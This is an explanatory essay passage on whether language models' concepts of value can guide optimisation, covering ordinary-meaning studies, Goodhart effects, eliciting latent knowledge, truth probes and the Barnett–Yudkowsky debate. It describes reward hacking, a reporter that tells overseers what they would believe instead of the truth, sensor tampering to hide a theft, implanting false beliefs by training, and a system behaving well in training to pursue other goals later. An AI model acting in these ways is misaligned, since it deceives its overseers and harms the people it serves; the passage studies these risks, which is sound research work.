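Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, asked 4,533 non-lawyers and 2,373 lawyers to interpret the texts in 180 real disputes where a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning. About three-quarters of respondents typically agreed on one reading, and the court had chosen that reading in about four out of five cases. When asked to predict the majority reading, leading AI models did about as well as the judges.

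If exactly 75 per cent of people share the majority reading in every case, a randomly chosen person agrees with the majority 75 per cent of the time, but with another randomly chosen person only about 63 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A model that sides with the majority in 80 per cent of cases is then a slightly better guide to common usage than a typical person, even though it is wrong about one case in five.

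The results are worse in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on whether an insurance policy covered the loss in 138 scenarios. About 30 people judged each scenario. In one, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. GPT-4 was still the best model, matching the human majority in 83 per cent of scenarios, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". However, the researchers had to fit GPT-4's cut-off between "yes" and "no" to the human data.

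Purushothama and colleagues also worded each question in nine ways, for example by asking whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered. The verdict stayed the same across all nine wordings in only nine of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Some of these wordings would confuse people too, and nobody tested all nine on human participants. But several models gave almost the same answer to every scenario, which suggests they were hardly applying the concept.

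Most of the 15 models were small and had little training after the initial stage of predicting text. Newer models handle changes of phrasing better. Purushothama and colleagues report a follow-up study in which GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, coped relatively well with them but still correlated too weakly with human judgments. *Speaking of Language* (2026) similarly reports that leading models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones but still sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

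Other results favour the models. Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, had GPT-4o play the parts of the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the meaning of "vehicle", and found no statistically significant difference between its answers and theirs. But the test could have missed a real difference, and the model's training data may have included material about the survey. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested whether people and models could infer the meaning of a missing contract term from the rest of the documents. The leading models were right 88 per cent of the time and lay people 55 per cent. However, the study used only three contracts, and the original contract supplies a correct answer for each missing term, while "well" in the sedation case may not have one.

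A comparison by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, comes closer to the manager's instruction, because it concerns a word that calls for a judgment of value. They asked 26 models for the "reasonable" amount of 25 things, such as the notice that a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of their 500 human participants answered the same questions, and the rest gave the ideal amount. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but the distributions differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions. These are some of the larger differences in the median answers:

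| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant may wait for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues observe that the models tended to favour governments and perhaps companies, and that their answers were slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, older or more educated. US law generally allows the government 90 days to carry out a removal order, so the models may have arrived at the figure of 90 days by recalling that rule, while people were judging what was fair. The researchers had also told the models to answer without reasoning, which makes such recall more likely.

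The models agreed with one another much more than people did. On the landlord question, nearly all of them said 24 hours. In a comparison of averages, a model that always gives the most common human answer will look more human than most people do. But disagreement is also useful information, because if half the nurses in the home would object to a practice, the system has a reason to ask before adopting it. A system whose concept contains only the average verdict lacks that reason. The same model might also run thousands of care homes and make the same mistake in all of them, whereas one nurse's mistake affects one ward.

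Researchers have also looked for contested concepts inside models. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared how two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and the much older BERT, respond internally to different kinds of text. They divided the average distance between two groups of sentences by the average distance within each group, so a ratio of 1 means no visible separation. Sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare gave ratios of about 1.4 and 1.5 in the two models. Tweets with and without hate speech, all about the 2020 US election, gave 1.01 in both. Telling the models to look for hate speech didn't separate the tweets.

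This may be weak evidence about whether the models can recognise hate speech. An overall distance depends mostly on whatever varies most, and GPT-OSS-20B represents a sentence with 2,880 numbers. Suppose only one of these numbers tracked hate, and its average differed between the two groups by six standard deviations. That number alone would be enough to sort nearly all the tweets correctly, but if the other numbers varied equally and independently, the ratio would rise by less than 1 per cent. Ponde and colleagues accept that poor separation doesn't make classification impossible. The labels are also doubtful. One tweet in the hateful group reads "Worship of dictator trump", which many people would call rude but not hateful, so even a model with a good concept of hate speech might not separate the groups.

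### Why searching makes rare errors matter

A concept that agrees with people in 98 per cent of cases may or may not be good enough to act on, depending on how the system chooses what to do. If the system encounters cases at random, it will go wrong about one time in fifty. But if it searches for the outcomes its concept rates most highly, it may go wrong nearly every time, because an outcome can get a very high rating either because it is very good or because the concept overrates it.

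*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small numerical example of this. Suppose its three options are plans for a resident's afternoon. The staff would normally choose a visit from friends 49 per cent of the time, television 49 per cent and a sedative 2 per cent. Each plan has a true value, q, which the system can't observe directly. The system's concept of "well" gives some weight to how calm the resident looks, s, so it rates each plan r = 0.6q + 0.4s.

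| Plan | How often staff choose it | True value q | Calm appearance s | System's rating r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit from friends | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Television | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Sedative | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across the plans that the staff would normally choose, the system's rating looks trustworthy. It correctly puts visits above television, and its correlation with the true value is about 0.88. But the sedative has the highest rating and the lowest value. Now let the system draw n plans at random from the staff's usual mix and carry out the one it rates most highly:

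| Plans considered | Chance of choosing the sedative | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Considering a few plans helps, because the system picks visits over television. Considering more mostly gives it more chances to find the sedative, and once it considers 19, the resident is worse off than if it had picked a plan at random. The concept is the same in every row. A manager who tested the system with five plans would have good reason to be pleased with it.

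This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in the training of language models, where developers use an imperfect automatic evaluator to score a model's answers. At first, better answers get higher scores. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual answers, which were rare in the evaluator's training data and may get high scores for superficial reasons.

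*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the result of more searching depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extremely good outcomes. If extremely good outcomes are more common, most of the top-rated options really are extremely good, and optimisation remains useful. If extreme errors are more common, optimisation becomes useless and may become harmful. Nobody knows which is true of a language model's concept of well-being, because ordinary cases include so few extremes.

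The type of error also matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) discusses earlier work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who treated human value as a combination of several attributes and identified conditions under which leaving out any one of them leads to catastrophe. When resources are limited, an optimiser will sacrifice whatever its goal omits to gain a little more of what the goal includes. A system whose concept of "well" omits curiosity would give up all of a resident's curiosity for a slight reduction in distress. A language model's concept probably does include curiosity, along with nearly everything else that people write about. It is more likely to give these things the wrong weights, and it is less clear how much damage that does.

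One way to avoid the problem is to act on a concept without searching for its extremes, as people mostly do. A good nurse does what nurses usually do, and uses her idea of well-being to choose between sensible options and notice when something is wrong, rather than to search for the ward arrangement that maximises it. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a formal version called quantilisation. The system picks at random from the top-rated fraction of the actions that people would ordinarily take. With the plans above, a system that picked from the top half would choose the sedative only 4 per cent of the time, and the average true value would be 0.88, which is higher than any amount of searching achieves.

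That result depends on the staff's good habits. In a home where the staff already sedated residents on 20 per cent of afternoons and split the rest equally between visits and television, the average would be 0.68 without the system and only 0.70 with it. The method also keeps the system close to ordinary practice, so the system won't discover much that ordinary practice has missed, and discoveries are a large part of what people want from capable AI.

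Language models already have some of this restraint, since they learned to produce what people would plausibly write. A model asked to plan an afternoon is likely to suggest the sort of thing carers suggest. But further training that rewards results is itself a search, and it can move the model away from these habits. The manager could instruct the system to use only familiar measures and to ask her about anything new. The system would then need to recognise when a measure is new in a way that matters, even if the notes describe it in familiar words.

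## Whether value words point to facts or to human judgments

*The Pointers Problem* opens with an AI that asks a person to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world, a genocide is going on in an obscure country, but none of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks this world about as highly as a peaceful one. The person ranks other worlds low because their pictures include mass graves, mostly in news coverage. The rule that best fits these answers is that genocide is bad when it gets into the news. An AI that followed this rule would keep killings out of the news instead of preventing them.

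The person's answers depend on their estimate of how good each world is. An AI that optimises this estimate will favour whatever biases it upwards, such as a lack of news. Wentworth adds that this diagnosis only makes sense if there is a real value that the estimate can get wrong. The diagnosis therefore assumes a solution to the pointers problem, which is the problem of identifying what in the world a person's values are about.

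Language models learn from text, which records what people noticed, believed and decided to write down. For the care home's system, "the residents are well" might refer to the residents' being well or to people's willingness to say that they are. The selection premise holds only if the phrase refers to the residents' being well. What people say can differ from how the residents are whenever the staff are mistaken, even when nothing about the situation is new.

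### Two ways to report on a diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the standard analysis of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video people like. Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of those might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there.

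If the AI can predict what the camera will show after the tampering, then in some sense it must have worked out that there will be tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest training an extra component, the *reporter*, which uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers can only train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases:

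- The *direct translator* finds whatever in the AI's world model corresponds to the question and converts it into an answer. If the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, this reporter looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the building" or "in the thief's bag".
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video, works out what a person who watched it would conclude, and gives that as the answer.

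A reporter that reports what is true and one that predicts what people would believe give different answers when tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when people most need the reporter. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose an easy question, whether a diamond is on a pedestal. People understand the question and agree that the answer doesn't depend on opinion. If developers can't be sure that training has given the reporter the right meaning for this question, they have even less reason to be sure about a word like "well".

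Mistakes in the training data make things worse. Suppose that inspectors label 10,000 descriptions of residents as "comfortable" or "not comfortable", and mislabel 100 of them because sedated people look peaceful. The direct translator matches 9,900 labels, while a human simulator that has learned how inspectors react to sedated people matches all 10,000. Training that rewards agreement with the labels will favour the human simulator, even though the simulator is wrong about those 100 residents.

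The human simulator gets a perfect score only if the mistakes follow a pattern. If only 60 came from sedation and the other 40 were slips of the pen, no reporter could learn to predict the slips, and the human simulator would match about 9,960, still more than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn its task, developers need an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The inspectors' rate is at least a hundred times too high.

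The report suggests that developers could penalise an answer only if a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative. A second AI could point out how the person might be wrong, so that people withhold judgment in doubtful cases. Developers could also train many reporters in different ways and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering.

Another approach is to check the answers for signs of simulation. Suppose a plan has a feature that looks harmless but makes tampering likely. The AI's world model gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the building defends the diamond successfully, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People don't know what the feature does and think both events equally unlikely, so when they see a safe-looking diamond, they consider the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator will therefore report tampering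 in about 25 per cent of cases and a successful defence in another 25 per cent. It will hardly ever report both together, although two unrelated events with those chances would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. Developers could penalise this pattern, but Christiano and colleagues also found a way for a dishonest reporter to adjust its answers and pass the test.

Perfect labels don't guarantee an honest reporter either, because a system that predicts the evaluator's answers then gets the same score as one that reports the truth. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two theorems about "robustly capable" systems, which earn the best possible score in every situation. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training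 but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among robustly capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluator. Their example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. It could learn to predict either whether code works or what the engineer would say, and nobody could tell which until it met a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

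The proofs assume that each question unambiguously refers to something that both people and the system represent. So even if everyone agrees what "works" refers to, training can still produce a system that answers a different question. But the second theorem shows only that this can happen, and real training methods are more likely to produce some systems than others. A language model has learned English before anyone grades its answers, which presumably makes it more likely to take a question in its ordinary sense. The theorems don't show how strong this tendency is or how much faulty grading it would take to override it.

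### Whether the value is the simplest fit

Wentworth hoped that such an inclination might be enough. In *Alignment By Default*, he accepts that any data about what people want is only a proxy for their values, because the data reflects the process that produced it, including the inspectors and their blind spots. But if the data is noisy enough, it may not reveal the details of that process. A model that already has a simple internal representation of human values could then score well by using that representation, and might never discover that modelling the inspectors would score better.

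In a review of the post, one reader gave an example of how this could work. Someone who doesn't speak your language points at one power socket and then at another. You conclude that they mean power sockets, rather than places you shouldn't touch with a screwdriver, although both meanings fit. Two examples are enough because you already have the concept of a power socket and it comes to mind first.

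Wentworth says the data has to fall within a window. It must be good enough to show that human values are relevant, but not good enough to expose the inspectors' habits, and he allows that there may be no such window. A rough calculation shows why the amount of data matters. Suppose that a learner prefers whichever explanation of the labels takes the fewest bits (yes-or-no choices) to write down. If it explains them by the residents' comfort, it also has to list the labels that don't fit. Picking out 1 exception among 100 labels takes about 7 bits, 10 among 1,000 takes about 78, and 100 among 10,000 takes about 800. Suppose also that the learner can refer to comfort almost for free, because it already has that concept, but would need 300 bits to describe the inspectors' habits. With 1,000 labels, comfort with its list of exceptions is the shorter explanation. With 10,000 labels, the inspectors'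 habits are shorter. More data from the same inspectors has made the result worse. (Real networks don't do this calculation, though their training does tend to favour simpler solutions.)

Wentworth thought it 70 per cent likely that the model has a simple representation of human values, and he gave this route a 10 to 20 per cent chance of producing an aligned system if it does. He also worried that if people try several training methods and keep the systems that seem to behave well, they will select for systems that look good, which repeats the same problem at a higher level.

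A reader of the post objected that a very good predictor would have a concept of what people *say* about values as well as a concept of human values, and probably several of the former, for different groups. If the training data consists of what people say, one of these concepts will fit it better than the concept of human values does, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one fits best. In the calculation above, the learner might then need only ten or so bits, instead of 300, to describe the inspectors' habits, because it would already have the concept "what care inspectors write" and would only need to pick it out. The window would then close after little more than 100 labels.

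Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the route to fail more often than not even if natural abstractions exist. He confirmed that his figure of 10 to 20 per cent was basically based on this problem, so the objection is no reason to lower it further. The same reader wondered whether developers could temporarily remove a model's concepts of what people say, so that training would have to rely on the values themselves. Those concepts might be easier to find than the values, though the reader didn't expect the idea to work.

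All this concerns goals that a system learns from labels. Stating the goal in words has an advantage, because the manager writes "comfortable" and not "what inspectors write". But most language models get further training from people's ratings of their answers, and this can teach a model to treat "comfortable" as if it meant "what inspectors write".

### Words that everyone can misapply

For some words, a human simulator is what people need. If the manager asks for a funny film, the system should predict what the residents will laugh at. Philosophers call a word *response-dependent* if its correct use depends on how people respond to things. "Funny" seems to be such a word, because it would be strange to insist that a joke was funny if nobody who understood it ever found it so. "Polite" is similar, since a whole country can hardly be wrong about whether its usual greeting is polite.

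"Alive" and "poisoned" differ from "polite" because whether they apply doesn't depend on what people think. A village can be poisoned by water that everyone believes is clean. One way to test a word is to put it into the sentence "Everyone thinks this is …, and always will, but it isn't." With "poisoned", the sentence describes something that could easily happen, but with "polite" it is hard to say what the sentence would mean.

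For response-dependent words, it matters whose responses count and under what conditions. Whether a resident is comfortable depends on how she feels, not on how she looks to an inspector. If "funny" meant whatever people laugh at, the system could make a dull film funny by drugging the audience. Most of us would say the film was still dull, so by "funny" we must mean what people laugh at in something like their normal state.

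Philosophers disagree about whether "good" points to a fact or to human judgments. The dispute goes back at least to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. One reason to think "good" points to a fact is that it behaves like "poisoned" in arguments. People who condemned slavery in societies that approved of it weren't contradicting themselves, as they would have been if "wrong" meant "disapproved of around here". Their opponents understood them, and most people now think they were right. One reason to think "good" depends on human judgments is that nobody has an instrument that detects goodness as a laboratory test detects arsenic. It is also hard to believe that something could be good if nobody would care about it, however long they thought about it. Other philosophers hold that "good"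 expresses approval and doesn't describe anything, so a direct translator would have no fact to report.

The word "well" covers several kinds of claim about a resident. Whether she has an infection doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Whether she is lonely depends on her own feelings, and whether her life has dignity may depend partly on the customs of the people around her. A system that treated all of these as matters of opinion would miss the infection. If it treated them all as medical facts, it might ignore her when she says that the new routine humiliates her.

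The system's designers can know that the human simulator is usually the wrong choice without settling the dispute about "good". Hardly any theory implies that a resident is well if an inspector would say so after reading a misleading note. Even people who think values come from human responses usually mean the responses of someone who knows what is going on.

### What people would judge if they knew more

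The words in a goal statement might therefore refer to what people would judge if they were fully informed and had time to think. This accounts for the genocide in Wentworth's example, since people who knew about it would rank that world very low. It also explains how a whole society can be wrong about slavery, even if no instrument could detect goodness.

It is much less clear that a language model has this concept. The reviewer who thought of the power sockets contrasted two meanings of "human values". The first is whatever people mean when they use the phrase, which a model will have learned from text. That usage is full of contradictions, and the reviewer expected an AI that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase to produce a lot of showy virtue and declarations of group loyalty. The second is what an ideal philosopher would mean after very long reflection.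 The reviewer admitted they wouldn't recognise this meaning even if they saw ten examples of it.

A system might not need to know in advance where people's reflection would lead. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it could keep people safe, preserve their options and let them answer the hard questions later. But those later judgments can also go wrong. In one of their examples, a brilliant marketer who only wants more paperclips in the world chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, that person sincerely decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing in their thinking looks like manipulation. A system that takes the person's considered judgment as the standard has no reason to protect them from the advertisement.

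Their proposed solution relies on such manipulation being rare. The person could have watched many other advertisements and, beforehand, wouldn't have cared which. After nearly all of them, the person would think a life of making paperclips was a waste. The system should therefore go by the judgment the person would reach in most of the futures that seemed equally good to them at the start.

The same report gives an example where that isn't right. Suppose that people reason well only in air like ours, and slowly go mad without noticing in most other mixtures of gases. If the system averages over all the mixtures, it will conclude that the mad judgments are correct. It needs a further assumption, such as that people think best in conditions like those they are used to. The report also proposes that people in one possible future should evaluate the others, so that a system can't improve its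 score by making the inhabitants of a bad world easy to please. In the care home, people other than the sedated residents would judge the sedation.

However designers settle these details, the word "informed" brings back the original difficulty. To judge what is happening in room 12, the manager needs someone or something to tell her about the sedative. A human simulator would give her only the conclusions she would have reached anyway. Reflection can help her decide how much a resident's curiosity matters, but only after she has a reliable report of the facts.

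### Tests of belief and fact

If models couldn't tell what is true from what someone believes, no wording could point them at one rather than the other. The best-known test of this is *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, who put 13,000 questions to 24 models. In one task, the user states a belief and then asks about it: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. GPT-4o gave it 98.2 per cent of the time when X was true but only 64.4 per cent when X was false. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

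These failures are the opposite of the one that matters here. The models gave the facts when asked for a belief, whereas a human simulator gives people's beliefs when asked for the facts. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) confirmed this with ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43 per cent of the answers consisted mainly of checking whether X was true. When X was false, these answers were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others.

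The wording had a large effect. With "I vaguely remember that X", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, while with "I seriously doubt that X" it was 14 points lower. For ordinary verbs of belief such as "think" and "suppose", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent when Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, and fell to 37.2 per cent when they told them to check. So the models could often separate the two questions, and one added sentence influenced which one they answered. The added sentence didn't work reliably, since models told not to check facts still got nearly a fifth of these answers wrong. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, which may do better.

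Both studies used simple claims whose truth is well known, so they can't show what a model does when people in general are mistaken. For this reason, some researchers have looked inside models instead. They train a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates whether a statement is true from the numbers inside a network as it processes the statement. Such probes work quite well even on topics they weren't trained on, which suggests that models represent something like truth in a consistent way.

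Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* why training to predict text might produce this. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. In a collection of news articles, they found that two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore use a text's claim that the moon landing was a hoax to better predict that the text will also call the Earth flat. The researchers then trained a tiny network on artificial sequences containing two facts, either both correct or both replaced at random. The network first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true sequences from false ones.

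But in their artificial world, the "true" fact about a subject is the one that appears most often in the training data, so there was no difference between truth and majority opinion for the network to learn. Ravfogel and colleagues describe what larger models encode in similar terms, as consistency with most of the training examples. If larger models encode only that, asking one for the truth will get the consensus.

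Some evidence suggests that models do better than this, at least for the beliefs of particular people. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". They put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on examples of a character's speech made it talk convincingly in character, but raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When someone challenged one of these beliefs, the model defended it only 14 per cent of the time. The model evidently distinguished what the character would say from what it otherwise treated as true.

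Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise what people of a given era believed, and compared it with the truth probe. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal states. The cosine of the angle between the two directions was −0.003, which means they were almost at right angles. This suggests that the truth probe wasn't merely detecting what people of that era would have said. It doesn't prove that the model has a well-organised concept of belief, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would give a similar figure.

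Training can also change what a model treats as true. One method, which trains a written description of a character into the model, raised the score of the character's false beliefs by 0.12, and the model then defended those beliefs 62 per cent of the time. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training can implant a false fact so that a model represents it as true and even the original fact as false, much as people who are consistently lied to come to believe the lie. A direct translator would therefore report only the model's best guess, which might come from whoever supplied the training text.

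None of these experiments separates truth from what well-informed people currently believe, because researchers can only label statements according to their own beliefs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates the same kind of ambiguity on a smaller scale. A probe trained only on cases where the true answer is also the prescribed one can't distinguish the two, even when the truth can still be read from the model's internal state. A better test of consensus against truth would need false claims that most of the training text repeats but the rest gives good reason to doubt.

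### Saying "whatever anyone believes"

People who trust goal statements have a good reply to much of this, which is that human language regularly distinguishes belief from fact. We say that someone seems well, claims to be well, thinks she is well or really is well. Detective stories, medical histories and reports of scandals in care homes all depend on the gap between what people believed and what happened. A model that didn't distinguish the two would predict such texts badly. The manager can therefore write: "Keep the residents well, and not just apparently well, whatever the records show and whether or not anyone notices." Nguyen and Salim's results suggest that a sentence like this can change which question a model answers.

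The reply works better for ordinary mistakes than for mistakes that nobody ever discovers. When an author writes that a patient seemed fine but was actually bleeding internally, somebody has discovered the bleeding. In text, "actually" nearly always introduces what people concluded in the end, so a model could learn that "actually well" means "well according to the last person to look into it". That standard would be considerably better than a hurried inspector's opinion, but it would not rule out neglect that no investigation would ever uncover.

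Still, a model can learn more from these stories than how they end. Someone who has read many accounts of hidden neglect knows the signs that came before the discovery, and can recognise them in a home where no one has found any neglect yet. The simplest explanation of these endings is that the neglect was there before anybody looked. A model that has learned this has a concept of unnoticed harm, and the manager's longer sentence may well lead it to use that concept.

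Later training then has to preserve that selection. If the inspectors keep missing the sedatives when they grade the system's reports, the 100 wrong labels will work against the manager's wording, however carefully she chose it. She could reduce this effect by grading some reports later, after blood tests, a review of the medicine chart or a resident's own account once the drug has worn off. The labels themselves favour a system that reports the facts over one that predicts first impressions only in cases where the first impression was wrong and somebody has since found out.

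## From understanding a goal to pursuing it

Suppose the manager's longer sentence works and the care home's system knows exactly which condition of the residents she means. The adoption premise also requires the system to act to bring that condition about. Matthew Barnett and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how much difficulty remains once a system correctly understands what is meant.

### Barnett's case

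Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, wrote that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had described two separate difficulties. The first was to specify a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and the second was to get a machine to care about maximising that function. He argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had come close to removing the first.

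Someone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. This made the model's understanding of human values usable, which even a perfect understanding would not be if the model lied or didn't answer. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask such questions of models that take in more than text, and use the answers as an adequate "human value function". He thought an average person's standard was high enough, because Yudkowsky's story of the burning building concerns judgments that the owner's brain already contains.

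Barnett cites a 2017 talk by MIRI researcher Nate Soares as evidence that MIRI once thought this was hard. Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this fairly realistic for fiction about AI, and the first difficulty he named was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cares about. In 2010, Yudkowsky had also applauded the remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett guesses that MIRI expected machines to understand language too late for it to help with alignment.

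Barnett concluded that MIRI should now expect alignment to be easier than it had thought, because one of two hard problems looked much less hard. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value.

### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people, including which answers they would approve of. In his view, getting something into a system's predictions is very different from getting it into the system's preferences, and only the second is hard in principle. The complexity of human values matters because it makes the second task harder, and nobody has a reliable way to give a machine even a simple preference. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but friction in them was never the main obstacle.

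The comparison is unfair in one respect, because perpetual motion is impossible, whereas people show that minds can come to care about others' welfare. Another participant on Yudkowsky's side gave a better reason for treating the two tasks differently, arguing that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. If the care home's system is wrong about dehydration, it will mispredict blood tests and hospital admissions, and the same faulty reasoning will probably cause mistakes elsewhere. Almost any training that rewards accurate prediction will tend to correct the error. But if the system puts good monthly reports ahead of residents' health, its predictions need not be any less accurate.

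One reader objected that developers decide which mistakes training penalises. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, a system that does the wrong thing scores lower, just as it would for a factual mistake. But training rewards behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different motives. A system that wants good reports, and believes that looking after the residents will earn them, will score as well as a system that wants the residents to be well. Their behaviour will differ only when the first system finds an easier way to get good reports.

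Other readers questioned whether the distinction applies to language models at all. One asked how anybody knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't share them. If developers can train a model to flatter people less, perhaps they have changed its motives. A sceptic replied with the example of someone asking for a dangerous chemical's recipe. The model's first word, "Sorry" or "Here", largely determines the rest of its reply, so a single pass through the network has to both interpret the question and apply whatever serves as the model's motive. A person might wonder who was asking and why, consider the consequences, and reread the answer before sending it. The sceptic doubted that the model's much slighter process should be called a motivational system. This argument is weaker for models that reason at length before they answer, because they can write out most of the steps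 a person would take.

A reader who supported Yudkowsky restated the disagreement in a more testable form. This reader granted that current models care about our preferences, but said the problem was always to make powerful systems care *robustly*. Such a system wouldn't also care about other things, such as the accuracy of its predictions. It would generalise correctly to new situations rather than just seek human approval in them. It would keep caring even when it searched much harder for ways to achieve its goal. These conditions are close to what a working pointer requires. The reader would become more optimistic if developers could build models that, without separate filters, nobody could trick into ignoring their guardrails.

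### Whether the model is more than a friend on the telephone

Another participant restated the dispute in terms of the compressed pointer. In this summary, Yudkowsky argues that human values are such a small target that a machine won't come to care about them by chance, while Barnett argues that a very short message can now specify them, because a program only has to query GPT about what is good. Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate.

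MIRI's side replied that a program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That instruction is short too, but nobody thinks it solves any part of alignment, and calling a moral philosopher instead wouldn't solve it either.

Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger knows nothing about the decision, can't absorb all the system's information, and thinks more slowly than the system. A language model inside the system has none of these limits, because it can use the same world model and follow the same reasoning. In the care home, a stranger would need a long briefing about the woman in room 12, while the model would already have her notes.

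This explains why the model's advice would be better informed, but not why the system would follow it. A person can know that they are being cruel and carry on. Having the concept inside the system is useful mainly because developers can try to connect it to the system's choices in several ways.

Yudkowsky also objected to the choice of concept. He wouldn't want a model's predictions of how people talk about morality to govern a superintelligence, and would prefer concepts such as low impact or *corrigibility*, which roughly means accepting correction from people. He said that these concepts aren't in the training data, because people don't have those values. A reader replied that people do write about them. They do, but much less than they write about pain or kindness, so a model has less text from which to learn what corrigibility requires in an unusual case.

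One participant joked that the program might end up calling GPT and asking what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks is good. That instruction is only slightly longer than the original, so a short message can specify the wrong goal about as easily as the right one.

### Why a better world model also helps the rivals

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made this point formally in the same thread. The better a system's world model, the less information it takes to point to human values, but the same is true of pointing to anything else. If training tends to produce the simplest goal that performs well, whether it produces the intended goal depends on how complex that goal is compared with the alternatives.

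Suppose it takes 20 bits to point to what the manager means by "well" and 12 bits to point to "what graders approve". Suppose also that each extra bit halves the chance that training will settle on a goal. The two goals then have weights of 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻¹², so the preference for simplicity favours the rival by 2⁸, or 256 to 1. These are the odds if a better world model changes the costs:

| World model | Intended goal | What graders approve | Odds in favour of the rival |
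|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 bits | 12 bits | 256 to 1 |
| Saves 8 bits on each | 12 bits | 4 bits | 256 to 1 |
| Halves both costs | 10 bits | 6 bits | 16 to 1 |
| Saves 10 bits on the intended goal, 2 on the rival | 10 bits | 10 bits | 1 to 1 |

A better world model therefore helps only if it saves more bits in specifying the intended goal than in specifying the rival goal. Barnett's evidence shows that the intended goal now takes few bits to specify, but not that it takes fewer than the alternatives.

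Rival goals can also be more likely than the intended one in total because there are so many of them. Hubinger was especially concerned about a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other long-term goal later. Very many goals would give a system this reason to behave well. If there were 4,096 of them and each took 25 bits to specify, five more than the intended goal, each would be 32 times less likely than the intended goal, but together they would be 128 times more likely. He found language models somewhat encouraging. The goal of predicting text may be very easy to specify, so training a system only to predict might produce a system that only predicts, though he thought this could go either way.

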